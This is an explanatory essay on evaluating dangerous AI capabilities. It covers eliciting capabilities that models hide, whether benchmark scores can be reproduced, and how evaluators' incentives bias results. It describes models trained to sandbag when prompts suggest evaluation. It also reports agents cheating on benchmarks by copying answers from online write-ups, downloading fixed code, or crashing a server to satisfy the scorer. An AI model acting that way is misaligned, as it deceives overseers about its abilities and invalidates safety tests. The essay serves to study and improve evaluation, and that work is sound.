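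Taylor and colleagues add that their models underperformed without reasoning about it. A model that had to reason about when to sandbag might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could appear in its transcripts. Or its capabilities might be harder to elicit, because it could adapt to the evaluator's attempts.

Le and colleagues found that a method that works against one kind of concealment can fail against another. Their method, reference-grafting, compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, finds the direction in which the two differ, and sets the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly. It matched fine-tuning on all eleven password-locked models. A direction learned from science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology. But a direction learned from models that had been told to underperform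 recovered roughly none of the lost performance in models that had been fine-tuned to underperform.

They also trained a model by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested it was being evaluated. This model had no password, so it is somewhat closer to a model that sandbags by its own strategy. It answered 85% of questions correctly without that cue and 4% with it, and grafting recovered 99% of the gap. But when they trained models to underperform in free text instead of in a single choice, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four training runs.

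Grafting also needs examples of honest behaviour for comparison, which the researchers could produce because they knew the password or the cue. When they worked without a password, recovery fell to about 28%. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding capabilities but has no password faces the same limitation.

The scoring method can also make recovery look better than it is. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only which option the model favoured. When the model wrote its answers freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when only coherent answers were counted.

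Redwood argues that a few stress tests with different kinds of underperformance would do much to answer these doubts, if there is also a good theoretical reason to expect elicitation to work. Even then, researchers can measure recovery only up to a level they already know how to reach, so they can't build a stress test for an ability that no known method brings out.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

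Fine-tuning can also push a score too high by teaching the model something it could not do before. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one demonstration raised the selectively underperforming model's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points, although it had been underperforming by only 13. The researchers kept the training stage that scored highest on the evaluation itself, so luck may explain part of the excess. The demonstration may also have shown the model a better way to use its tools.

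A clearer example is noughts and crosses, where most of the models, including some with no hidden ability, won or drew nearly every game after training on one demonstration game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

An evaluator can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one by the starting score, because both may produce the same failures. Nor does improvement with more data settle it, since both improve. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model has to absorb from the training examples. They define excess description length (EDL) as

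EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprisal, in bits, of the i-th correct answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the average surprisal of new answers after training. Surprisal is higher when the model gives an answer a lower probability, and an answer with a probability of one half, like the result of a fair coin toss, has a surprisal of one bit.

Suppose two models start by guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, so their loss is one bit per answer, and both end with the same score. The first model already has the ability and needs only two examples to identify the task, after which its loss drops to 0.1 bits. Its EDL is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. The second model has to learn the skill, and its loss stays at one bit until it has seen 60 examples, then also drops to 0.1 bits. Its EDL is 60 × 0.9 = 54 bits.

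EDL per example also changes differently in the two cases as the amount of data grows. For the model with the hidden ability, it falls from 0.9 bits with two examples to 0.018 with a hundred. For the other model, it is zero with 30 examples, because the model has learned nothing useful yet, then rises to 0.9 with 60 and falls to 0.54 with a hundred. Donoway and colleagues expect that, in general, a steady fall suggests elicitation and an initial rise suggests teaching.

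Experiments fit this idea. *Bits That Count* found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and sometimes only a few bits from one example. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication made a related task look like elicitation and cut the information it needed by a factor of about ten to a hundred. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many parameters training could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters leave little room to store a new skill, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

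The measure depends on the training method, so two teams can compare their values only if they train in the same way. So far it covers only training on demonstrations. Learning the required answer format can produce an early fall that looks like elicitation even when the skill itself is new. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Who can fine-tune the model determines whether the distinction between teaching a skill and revealing one affects a safety decision. If the developer has published the parameters, an attacker can fine-tune the model, and teaching it a skill with 60 examples is almost as easy as revealing one with two. If users can only send prompts, a score that rose because fine-tuning taught the model a new skill overstates the danger.

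### Practical tests of sufficiency

Scores that level off as elicitation effort increases are the easiest evidence to get that elicitation was sufficient, but they cover only the methods the evaluator tried. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, scores levelled off well below what the models could achieve with the password. Scores can also level off at a weaker model's level because the tested model is imitating the weaker one.

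An evaluator can learn more by asking a second team to beat the score. If the team fails, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was to find a better protocol if one existed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some feasible protocol would take the model over a safety threshold, and that the team would find such a protocol 70% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

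(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If the second team had only a 30% chance of finding it, the probability would fall only to about 15%. If a third team with the same 70% chance also failed to find it, the 7% would fall to about 2%, provided that its chance of success was independent of the second team's. The 7% would hardly change if both teams tried the same things.

Time limits can make a team much weaker than its skills suggest. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the team had 80 person-hours once it was allowed to train the models. It did not get to training on the hacking challenges, where a single demonstration would have raised one model's score by 35 points. When the threat comes from people, Redwood suggests comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of the attackers they represent. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch terrorists acting alone, but not everyone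 who works on openly published models.

An evaluator can use planted abilities to estimate the team's chance of success. The evaluator could hide abilities in ten copies of a similar model, using several kinds of lock, and give the copies to the team without the passwords. If the team recovers seven, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Even ten out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 75%. These margins apply to real failures only if those failures resemble the planted ones, and testing more copies cannot establish that. If the team recovers few of the planted abilities, its low scores deserve little trust.

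The remaining test compares the score with what users later achieve. It covers methods the evaluator's team didn't think of, and it involves real failures rather than planted ones. If users quickly exceed the score with techniques already public at the time of the evaluation, the elicitation was insufficient, and METR's declaration that no easy improvement was known would look careless. If users needed a technique invented a year later to exceed the score, the evaluator may have done everything possible at the time, but the safety margin was too small.

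A lack of reports from users is weaker evidence, because successful attackers have good reason not to publish. The comparison also comes after release, so it can prevent harm only if the developer can still restrict the model.

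## Whether a written specification lets another team get the same number

An evaluator who has elicited a model well still has to describe the work so that another team can repeat it. A researcher could test a description by giving it to several teams, having them run the evaluation without consulting one another, and comparing the scores. No one seems to have run such a test on AI agents. The closest thing is a joint exercise that nine members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reported in January 2026.

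### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and judged transcripts. In the strand on hacking, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia all ran models. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode.

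The three bodies agreed on a baseline protocol with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, tools for running shell commands and Python code, and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). Each body then varied different settings.

| Setting | What they tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F hardly changed |
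| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost none |
| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five |
| Prompt | Two versions with extra reasoning instructions | No significant effect |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no shell tools | No significant effect, but much higher token use |

The exercise did not test reproducibility. The baseline runs were meant to keep the teams' setups consistent, but Seah and colleagues do not compare the teams' baseline scores. The teams also worked together, and the UK institute suggested code for connecting to the models. The exercise therefore shows the effect of deliberately changing a setting, but not how much three teams' results differ when they try to keep everything the same.

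The results show which omissions from a specification would matter most. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, and temperature was the only other setting with a significant effect. The other settings may still have had moderate effects, because the margins of error were wide. On Intercode, for instance, one of the new prompts lowered Model F's success rate from 56.5% to 50.8%.

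Specifying the temperature alone is also not enough. Model F sampled only from the 64 most likely next tokens, and only from those that made up the top 95% of the probability. Model E had neither restriction. Seah and colleagues think this is why a high temperature hurt only Model E's performance. Its average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature and the highest. A team that copied the temperature but not the other two settings could get quite different results.

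The write-up's list of key findings swaps the two models. The statistical analysis and the charts both show that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, so a team that relied on the list would be careful about the temperature of the wrong model.

Faults in the testing environment may have mattered more than most of the settings. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed Task 7 on all ten attempts. In the transcript the researchers examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The prompt for Task 79 referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

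A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much these faults lowered the scores. In the baseline runs for the prompt experiments, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and Model F solved 56.5%. If faults affected the same shares of failures there, and every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, the scores would have been about 72% for Model E and 74% for Model F. The actual effect was surely smaller, since a fault can occur in an attempt that would have failed anyway. Even so, a second team whose downloads worked could follow the same specification and report a noticeably smaller gap between the models.

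### What benchmark documentation leaves out

Reconstructing a published benchmark is a good test of its specification, because the second team has only what the first team released. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, and ran ten models on them. For each benchmark they looked for nine pieces of information:

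- the prompt template
- the chat formatting, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins
- temperature and related settings
- the maximum length of a reply
- stop sequences, which are strings of text that end the reply
- the rule for extracting an answer from the reply
- the rule for scoring it
- whether unreadable answers count in the total
- the way separate scores combine into one

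The documentation omitted 36 of the 72 items (nine for each of the eight benchmarks). For another eight, the documentation and the released materials did not define the same procedure. The remaining 28 items were both documented and consistent with the code, so a team working from documentation alone would have had to guess or choose the other 44, or 61%. None of the benchmarks documented its stop sequences.

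One missing detail can invalidate a score. The code for SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions, limits replies to five tokens, which is enough for a few letters. Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16 tokens, so every request returned an error message. The scoring code searched these messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

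The table shows this case and four others in which one choice changed a model's score by at least 40 points.

| Benchmark and model | The choice | Score with the first option | Score with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Limit replies to 5 tokens, or to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Stop at the first line break, or let the reply finish | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Require an exact match, or check only the start of the reply | 0.3% | 80.0% |
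| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | Use the released code's word-choice settings, or the paper's | 17.2% | 57.2% |
| CTI-Bench (root causes), Gemma-4 | Count unreadable answers as wrong, or leave them out | 0.2% | 100.0% |

In the last row, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. In the CyberMetric row, two careful teams could get scores 40 points apart if one followed the paper and the other ran the code.

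These are the most extreme cases the audit found, and several affected only one of the ten models. Among the eight models affected by differences between extraction rules, the median effect was 1.3 points. The extreme cases are the easiest to catch. A score of 0.3% on multiple-choice questions is far worse than guessing, and any evaluator who reported the share of unreadable answers would notice the problem. A fault that lowers a score by five points is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary difference between models.

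Berriche and colleagues recommend releasing the settings as code that others can run, rather than only describing them. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results.

However, shared code does not make a result correct. A second team that ran SecEval's code on GPT-5.4 through Azure would get the same meaningless score of about 0.3%. A team using a service that accepts five-token limits might get a sensible score from the same code. To judge which result to believe, a third party needs the models' replies as well as the code.

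Saved replies also let a second team check the scoring exactly. If the first team publishes everything the model wrote, the second team can apply the scoring rule again without paying to run the model, and should get the same number. Any difference must come from scoring. Testing a change to the prompt, the reply limit or the scaffold requires new runs, and their results vary partly by chance.

Evaluators can't determine from code what the benchmark's makers meant, either. Some hacking groups have several names, and a scorer has to decide which names refer to the same group and whether naming a related group earns partial credit. On CTI-Bench, crediting related groups raised scores by up to 30 points. Berriche and colleagues wrote their own standard software for all eight benchmarks, and acknowledge that other choices would have been defensible. Once someone has made such a decision, a specification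 can record it so that everyone scores the same way.

### When the model or the internet changes

Two teams can run identical code but test different versions of a model. A company that hosts a model may store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation) or limit how much text the model can read. The software that runs the model can also have bugs, and the wrong chat format can make the model's answers worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such faults are hard to detect from an average score. They are a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves, but commercial providers can cause them too.

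The International Network advises evaluators to run their exploratory tasks first and compare the results with scores from the developer or other evaluators. That set has only two to five tasks, which is enough to catch a model that produces gibberish but not one that has become somewhat worse. Suppose a model solves 80% of such tasks when served correctly and 60% when served badly. An evaluator who accepted at least four out of five as normal would accept the correctly served model 74% of the time, but would also miss the fault in the badly served one 34% of the time. A larger set of tuning tasks would give a better comparison.

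A host can also replace a model with a newer one under the same name, as the maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard discovered. For open models, a team can avoid this problem by recording a hash, a short code calculated from the parameter files that changes if the files do. For closed models, Berriche and colleagues recommend recording the exact identifier and the time of each run. If the developer later withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the runs, and saved transcripts are the only evidence left to check.

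The internet also changes, and some agents use it to look up answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that invalidates the result. They distinguish between finding information that gives away the solution and satisfying the scoring software without doing the task.

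NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes models cheating on three benchmarks. On Cybench, GPT-5 and o3 found write-ups of old hacking competitions online and copied the hidden strings from them. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair and read how someone else had fixed the fault. On a private version of CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a particular software flaw, GPT-4o instead sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding. The scoring software checked only whether the server had gone down.

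Successful cheating was fairly rare in these transcripts. Hamin and Edelman found it in at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 4.8% of CVE-Bench transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. But these rates combine several models, and all the test gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks that way, adding one percentage point to its score. The problem has also become much larger for some newer models. In METR's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheated runs were counted.

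A specification therefore has to state what agents may reach on the internet, and neither open access nor a full block works for every task. CAISI had left the connection open so that agents could install the software that SWE-bench tasks need, and o3 used the same installation tools to get the newer code. In the joint exercise, agents failed because they could not download files. One solution is to block the internet but supply local copies of the necessary packages from before the fix was published. This also keeps the test the same over time, since agents tested next year with an open connection could find write-ups that do not exist today.

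Teams also need to detect cheating in the same way. CAISI used a language model to flag suspicious transcripts, and people then confirmed the successful cases. NIST notes that the tool may have missed some cheating. If two teams both count cheating as failure, the team with the better detector will report the lower score.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. The International Network still cited the initial draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft, open for comment until February 2027, on studies of how much AI helps people.

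According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft advises evaluators to document the protocol's settings, track results and qualify their claims. It suggests they consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of attempts per task as a choice that balances cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers object to this and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can considerably overstate or understate what an agent does. They ran each task five times in their own study.

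The International Network's document of July 2026 has a more detailed list of records. Evaluators should keep:

- the model's version and provider
- the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation code
- prompt templates, model settings and scoring settings
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- full transcripts, including those of any language model that did the scoring
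- a label on each run for its purpose, such as debugging, tuning or final test
- the settings they tried and discarded, with reasons

This would fill most of the gaps that Berriche and colleagues found. But the document formally excludes evaluations of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers elsewhere for advice on scaffolds, which can change scores by tens of points. It also leaves open which records a team with little money should prioritize and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation is good practice.

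The International Network also points to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the code's chapter on safety and security, Appendix 3 obliges developers to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means that it holds under real conditions. A developer could keep every record on the International Network's list and still not have demonstrated reproducibility, because that takes a second result. The reproducibility requirement also has little force until someone decides how close the second result must be to the first.

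Evaluators can also change their rules after they see the scores, a weakness that preregistration addresses. Regulators in most countries already require it for clinical trials. PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, has evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all three before they run anything. Evaluators may revise the plan later, but they have to document and justify each departure. In the International Network's version, the team also drafts and approves its report of the results before it starts work with the model.

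Elicitation is hard to fit into this scheme because nobody knows the best prompt in advance. An evaluator can still register how they will search for it: which tasks to tune on, how many hours to spend, when to stop and how to treat each type of failure. In the earlier example, two teams reported 76% and 70% because only one had patched the browser. If both had registered whether they would patch it, a reader would at least know that neither team made that choice to move its score above or below the threshold.

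### A specification for a 40-task coding evaluation

The table below is an invented specification for testing whether a model can repair faulty programs. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 70% of such tasks.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the elicitation described here, the model solves fewer than 70% of the test tasks on average. The team makes this claim only if the score is below 62%. |
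| Tasks and splits | 40 private tasks, version 1.2.0: three for exploration, 12 for tuning and 25 for the final test. A list assigns each task to a group, and the tuning and test groups have the same mix of difficulty. |
| Model and provider | Exact version identifier, the developer's own service, safeguards off, and the date and time of every run |
| Model settings | Highest reasoning effort; temperature and all related settings written out, even if they are defaults; no stop sequences; replies of up to 32,000 tokens |
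| Scaffold and environment | Commit hash of the scaffold and hash of the machine image; shell and text editor; no internet, but a local copy of packages dated before each fix |
| Prompts | Full text of the final prompts, stored with the code, and of every prompt the team rejected |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt, including reasoning and repeated input, and at most two hours; the prompt states both limits |
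| Attempts | Five per test task, or 125 runs; the score is the share that succeed |
| Permitted tuning | At most 40 person-hours, 25 protocols and $5,000 of computing, on the exploration and tuning tasks only |
| Failure rules | Rerun after a machine or connection fault. Count refusals, early stopping and exhausted budgets as failures. Count cheating as failure, but also report the score with it counted as success. Two people label every failed or suspicious run. |
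| Scoring | Hidden tests run on a clean machine; a missing or unreadable repair counts as a failure; the total is always 125 |
| Tolerance | Eight points if the second team reuses the final prompts and scaffold; 12 points if it repeats the tuning |

Fixing the total at 125 prevents a model from scoring 100% when only two of its answers are readable. Because companies count tokens differently, the specification includes reasoning and repeated input in the token budget. The split departs from the International Network's rule of thumb, which would leave only eight to 12 of the 40 tasks for the final test.

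How to handle refusals and early stops is also debatable. Under METR's guidelines, a team would treat many of them as spurious failures and repair them. Under this specification, the team has to deal with them during tuning, and any that remain in the final test count as failures. This makes the score easier to reproduce but may make it too low. A team that saw many refusals in the final test would have to report them, and probably shouldn't make the claim at all.

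The tolerance comes from a calculation of how much two scores would differ by chance. Suppose the model always solves ten of the 25 test tasks, never solves five, and solves the other ten half the time, for an average of 60%. Only the last ten tasks add random variation. With five attempts each, the standard deviation of one team's score is

√(10 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 5) / 25 ≈ 2.8 points

The standard deviation of the difference between two teams' scores is √2 times that of a single team's score, or 4.0 points. If the teams' setups are equivalent, their scores should differ by less than about eight points 95% of the time. The first team can estimate this tolerance from its own repeated runs and should publish it before the second team starts. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the tolerance would have to be about 12 points.

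The first team's score must be below 62% because the threshold is 70% and two scores count as agreeing if they are within eight points of each other. Scores of 66% and 73% would agree but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the first score is below 62%, any second score that agrees with it is below 70%.

The two teams' scores can agree within the tolerance even if their setups aren't equivalent. If a mistake by the second team lowered the model's true success rate by eight points, the scores would still agree about half the time. With 20 attempts per task instead of five, the tolerance would shrink to about four points and the teams would nearly always notice such a mistake, but the runs would cost four times as much.

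Teams can find mistakes with less work by comparing results task by task. Suppose the model solved one task in all five of the first team's runs and in none of the second team's five. If the setups were equivalent, the chance of this on a given task would be at most about one in 1,000. The chance of a split like this, in either direction, on at least one of the 25 tasks would be no more than about 5%. The teams should therefore read the transcripts for that task, even if their total scores agree. They may find a failed download or a misnamed file like those in the joint exercise.

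The second tolerance applies to a harder kind of repetition. A team that reuses the final prompts checks only whether the first team described its protocol correctly. A team that starts again, with the same 40 hours and the same tuning tasks, checks whether the permitted effort leads to a similar score whoever makes it. Its prompts will be different, so the tolerance has to include variation between teams as well as chance. If differences in tuning have a standard deviation of three points per team, the tolerance is

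1.96 × √(4² + 2 × 3²) ≈ 11.4 points

which rounds up to 12. For any agreeing score to stay below the threshold after renewed tuning, the first team would need a score below 58%.

The second team also needs the tasks. If the first team publishes them, later models may learn the answers in training or find them online. If it keeps them private, only teams it trusts can repeat the evaluation. Evaluators could share the tasks confidentially with a few other teams and publish everything else, but the public would have to take those teams' word that the scores agreed.

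The three points for differences in tuning are a guess, because nobody has published the measurements needed to replace it. Estimating the figure would require several teams to tune the same model separately under the same limits. A figure for the easier kind of repetition may take much less work to produce, because the three bodies in the joint exercise could publish their baseline results side by side if they kept them separate.

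## How an evaluator's incentives can change a result

The three-point allowance for differences in tuning assumes that teams differ at random. If a team benefits from a high or a low score, its choices may all push the score in that direction. More runs will not remove this bias, and each choice may look reasonable to a reader who examines it on its own.

### How a score can move without falsification

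Suppose a model makes 100 runs and the scoring software counts 60 as successes. In five of the 60, the model cheated. In five of the 40 failures, the software rejected a correct answer. An evaluator who reads every transcript corrects both kinds of error and reports 60%. An evaluator who reads only the failures reports 65%, and one who reads only the successes reports 55%. Each correction is right, but the score depends on which transcripts the evaluator read. People usually check a result more carefully when they dislike it, so someone hoping for a low score may read only the successes.

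Elicitation involves many such choices. The table lists four hypothetical examples for a test of dangerous capabilities. A competent evaluator could defend either option in each row.

| Choice | Option that gives the lower score | Option that gives the higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop tuning | After 20 hours, when gains have slowed | After 60 hours | 4 points |
| Which failures to forgive | Count refusals as failures | Rerun tasks the model refused | 3 points |
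| Which scaffold to report | The average of three that work | The best of the three | 3 points |
| How large a token budget to allow | 5 million | 20 million | 4 points |

If the effects add up, the same model could score anywhere from 58% to 72%. An evaluator who decided each row by tossing a coin would report 65% on average, and would pick all four lower options only one time in 16. An evaluator who leaned slightly, picking the lower option 70% of the time, would report 62.2% on average, less than three points lower. But if the safety threshold is 68%, the first evaluator has a 31% chance of reporting that the model has reached it, and the second has only an 8% chance.

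A single evaluation could not reveal this evaluator's bias, because the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the coin-tossing evaluator's scores, which is 3.5 points. The evaluator may not notice the bias either, since each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

### Which way each party leans

The direction of the lean depends on who is testing and what the score is for.

| Who tests | What they test | Score they gain from |
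|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model on a benchmark that customers read | High |
| Developer | Its own model on a danger test | Low |
| Developer | A competitor's model, for comparison | Low |
| Evaluator who depends on the developer for fees or access | A danger test | Low |
| Evaluator who depends on public attention or grants for risk research | A danger test | High |
| Maker of a new benchmark | Current models | Low, since a benchmark that models already solve attracts little interest |

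A developer has an incentive to score high on a test of repairing software, because that helps sell the model, and to score low on a test of finding software flaws, because a high score can trigger extra safeguards. Both tests draw on the ability to read code and may measure much the same skill, so a reader can compare their protocols. If the developer allowed 20 million tokens and a carefully tuned scaffold for the repair score in its launch chart, but two million tokens and a default scaffold for the flaw-finding test, it should explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, for instance that the flaw-finding test had to run on isolated machines with less capacity.

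Developers also have reasons to elicit well on danger tests. A company looks careless if users exceed its reported score within weeks, and some customers and investors may be impressed by a model powerful enough to be dangerous. These reasons are probably weaker than the incentive to avoid delaying a release, but they make the direction less certain than it appears in the table.

An outside evaluator who wants another contract, or early access to the next model, has a reason to avoid offending the developer. The evaluator can lower a score without being asked to, by stopping tuning a little sooner or describing a borderline failure as a real one. Government institutes usually don't need the developer's money, but they often need its cooperation to test a model before release or without safeguards.

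Developers can also get a favourable result by choosing the evaluator. Suppose five honest teams with different habits would score the same model at 56%, 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%. A developer that knows their habits can hire the first team and get a score eight points below the average, although no team changed anything to please it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can judge the evaluators too, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones.

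An evaluator who benefits from alarming results can use the same freedom to raise the score instead. They can keep tuning until the score is striking, report the best scaffold and count doubtful successes. For example, an organisation that wanted headlines could have published the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that counts cheating as success and left out METR's much lower official figure.

A bias is less of a problem when the evaluator declares it, because readers can then allow for it. Readers of METR's 2024 guidelines, for example, know that the rules favour higher scores. This isn't possible when the evaluator hides the bias or hasn't noticed it. Readers also can't rely on a friendly evaluator and an alarmist one to cancel each other out, since their biases may differ in size.

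A short deadline lowers scores even when nobody wants a low score, because most elicitation work raises the capability that evaluators measure. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the testing team ran out of time before it could try the training that would have revealed one model's hacking ability. If a developer gives an outside evaluator three days to test a model before release, the model will probably score lower on dangerous capabilities than it would have with three weeks of testing.

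Hurry can also affect a developer's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The company found three and disclosed them in July. To disclose quickly, it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts, though there was no sign of bad faith. In August, staff collecting material for an outside review by METR found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

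### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from environmental regulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment described below choose and pay the private firms that audit them. The rules had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

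Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
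- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

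Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit.

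The four changes reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting remained: for suspended particles, auditors under the new arrangement still placed 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Plants responded to the stricter audits by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

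Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported higher pollution at plants where the new rules applied than at plants that paid them directly. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the improvement did not come from better firms joining the new scheme.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A plant can still bribe auditors who receive a higher fee if nobody checks their work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their own auditors. The researchers also found some nonrandomized evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further.

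Low fees were part of the problem too. Plants under the old arrangement paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements they reported.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation in that they depend on judgment as well as measurement. A company that wants to borrow often pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

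One would expect this pattern if payment influenced the ratings, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned companies to agencies at random. The companies that brought in the most business may also have been the ones that two honest agencies would rate differently.

Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared how two teams at the same agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans and other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. This suggests that incentives can differ within one organisation. An AI developer might see a similar difference if its safety staff and product staff test the same model.

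### What carries over to AI testing

Several conditions in Gujarat also exist in AI testing. The organisation under test often chooses the evaluator, pays for the work or controls access. A threshold determines whether the result has serious consequences. The evaluator may also have too little time or money to test properly.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI evaluation, because many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up readings. An AI evaluator would have to fake transcripts to do the same, which is riskier than choosing a convenient scaffold. But an AI evaluator can shift a result further without fraud than a pollution auditor can. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was hard to excuse, whereas two AI evaluators can differ by ten points through reasonable choices alone.

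Repeat tests would catch an evaluator who understated a model's capability to favor its developer more reliably than one who exaggerated it. If a second team gets a clearly higher score without cheating or leaked answers, the first team did too little elicitation. A lower score may only mean that the second team tried less hard, so to expose exaggeration, someone has to reread the original transcripts and check whether the successes were real.

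Random checks also work better when each evaluator runs many tests. If each test had a separate 20% chance of being repeated, a Gujarat team that audited 15 plants a year, the legal maximum, would have gone unchecked in about 4% of years (0.8¹⁵). An AI evaluator who tests three models a year would go unchecked in 51% of years. Regulators would have to repeat a much larger share of AI evaluations to give evaluators the same expectation of being caught.

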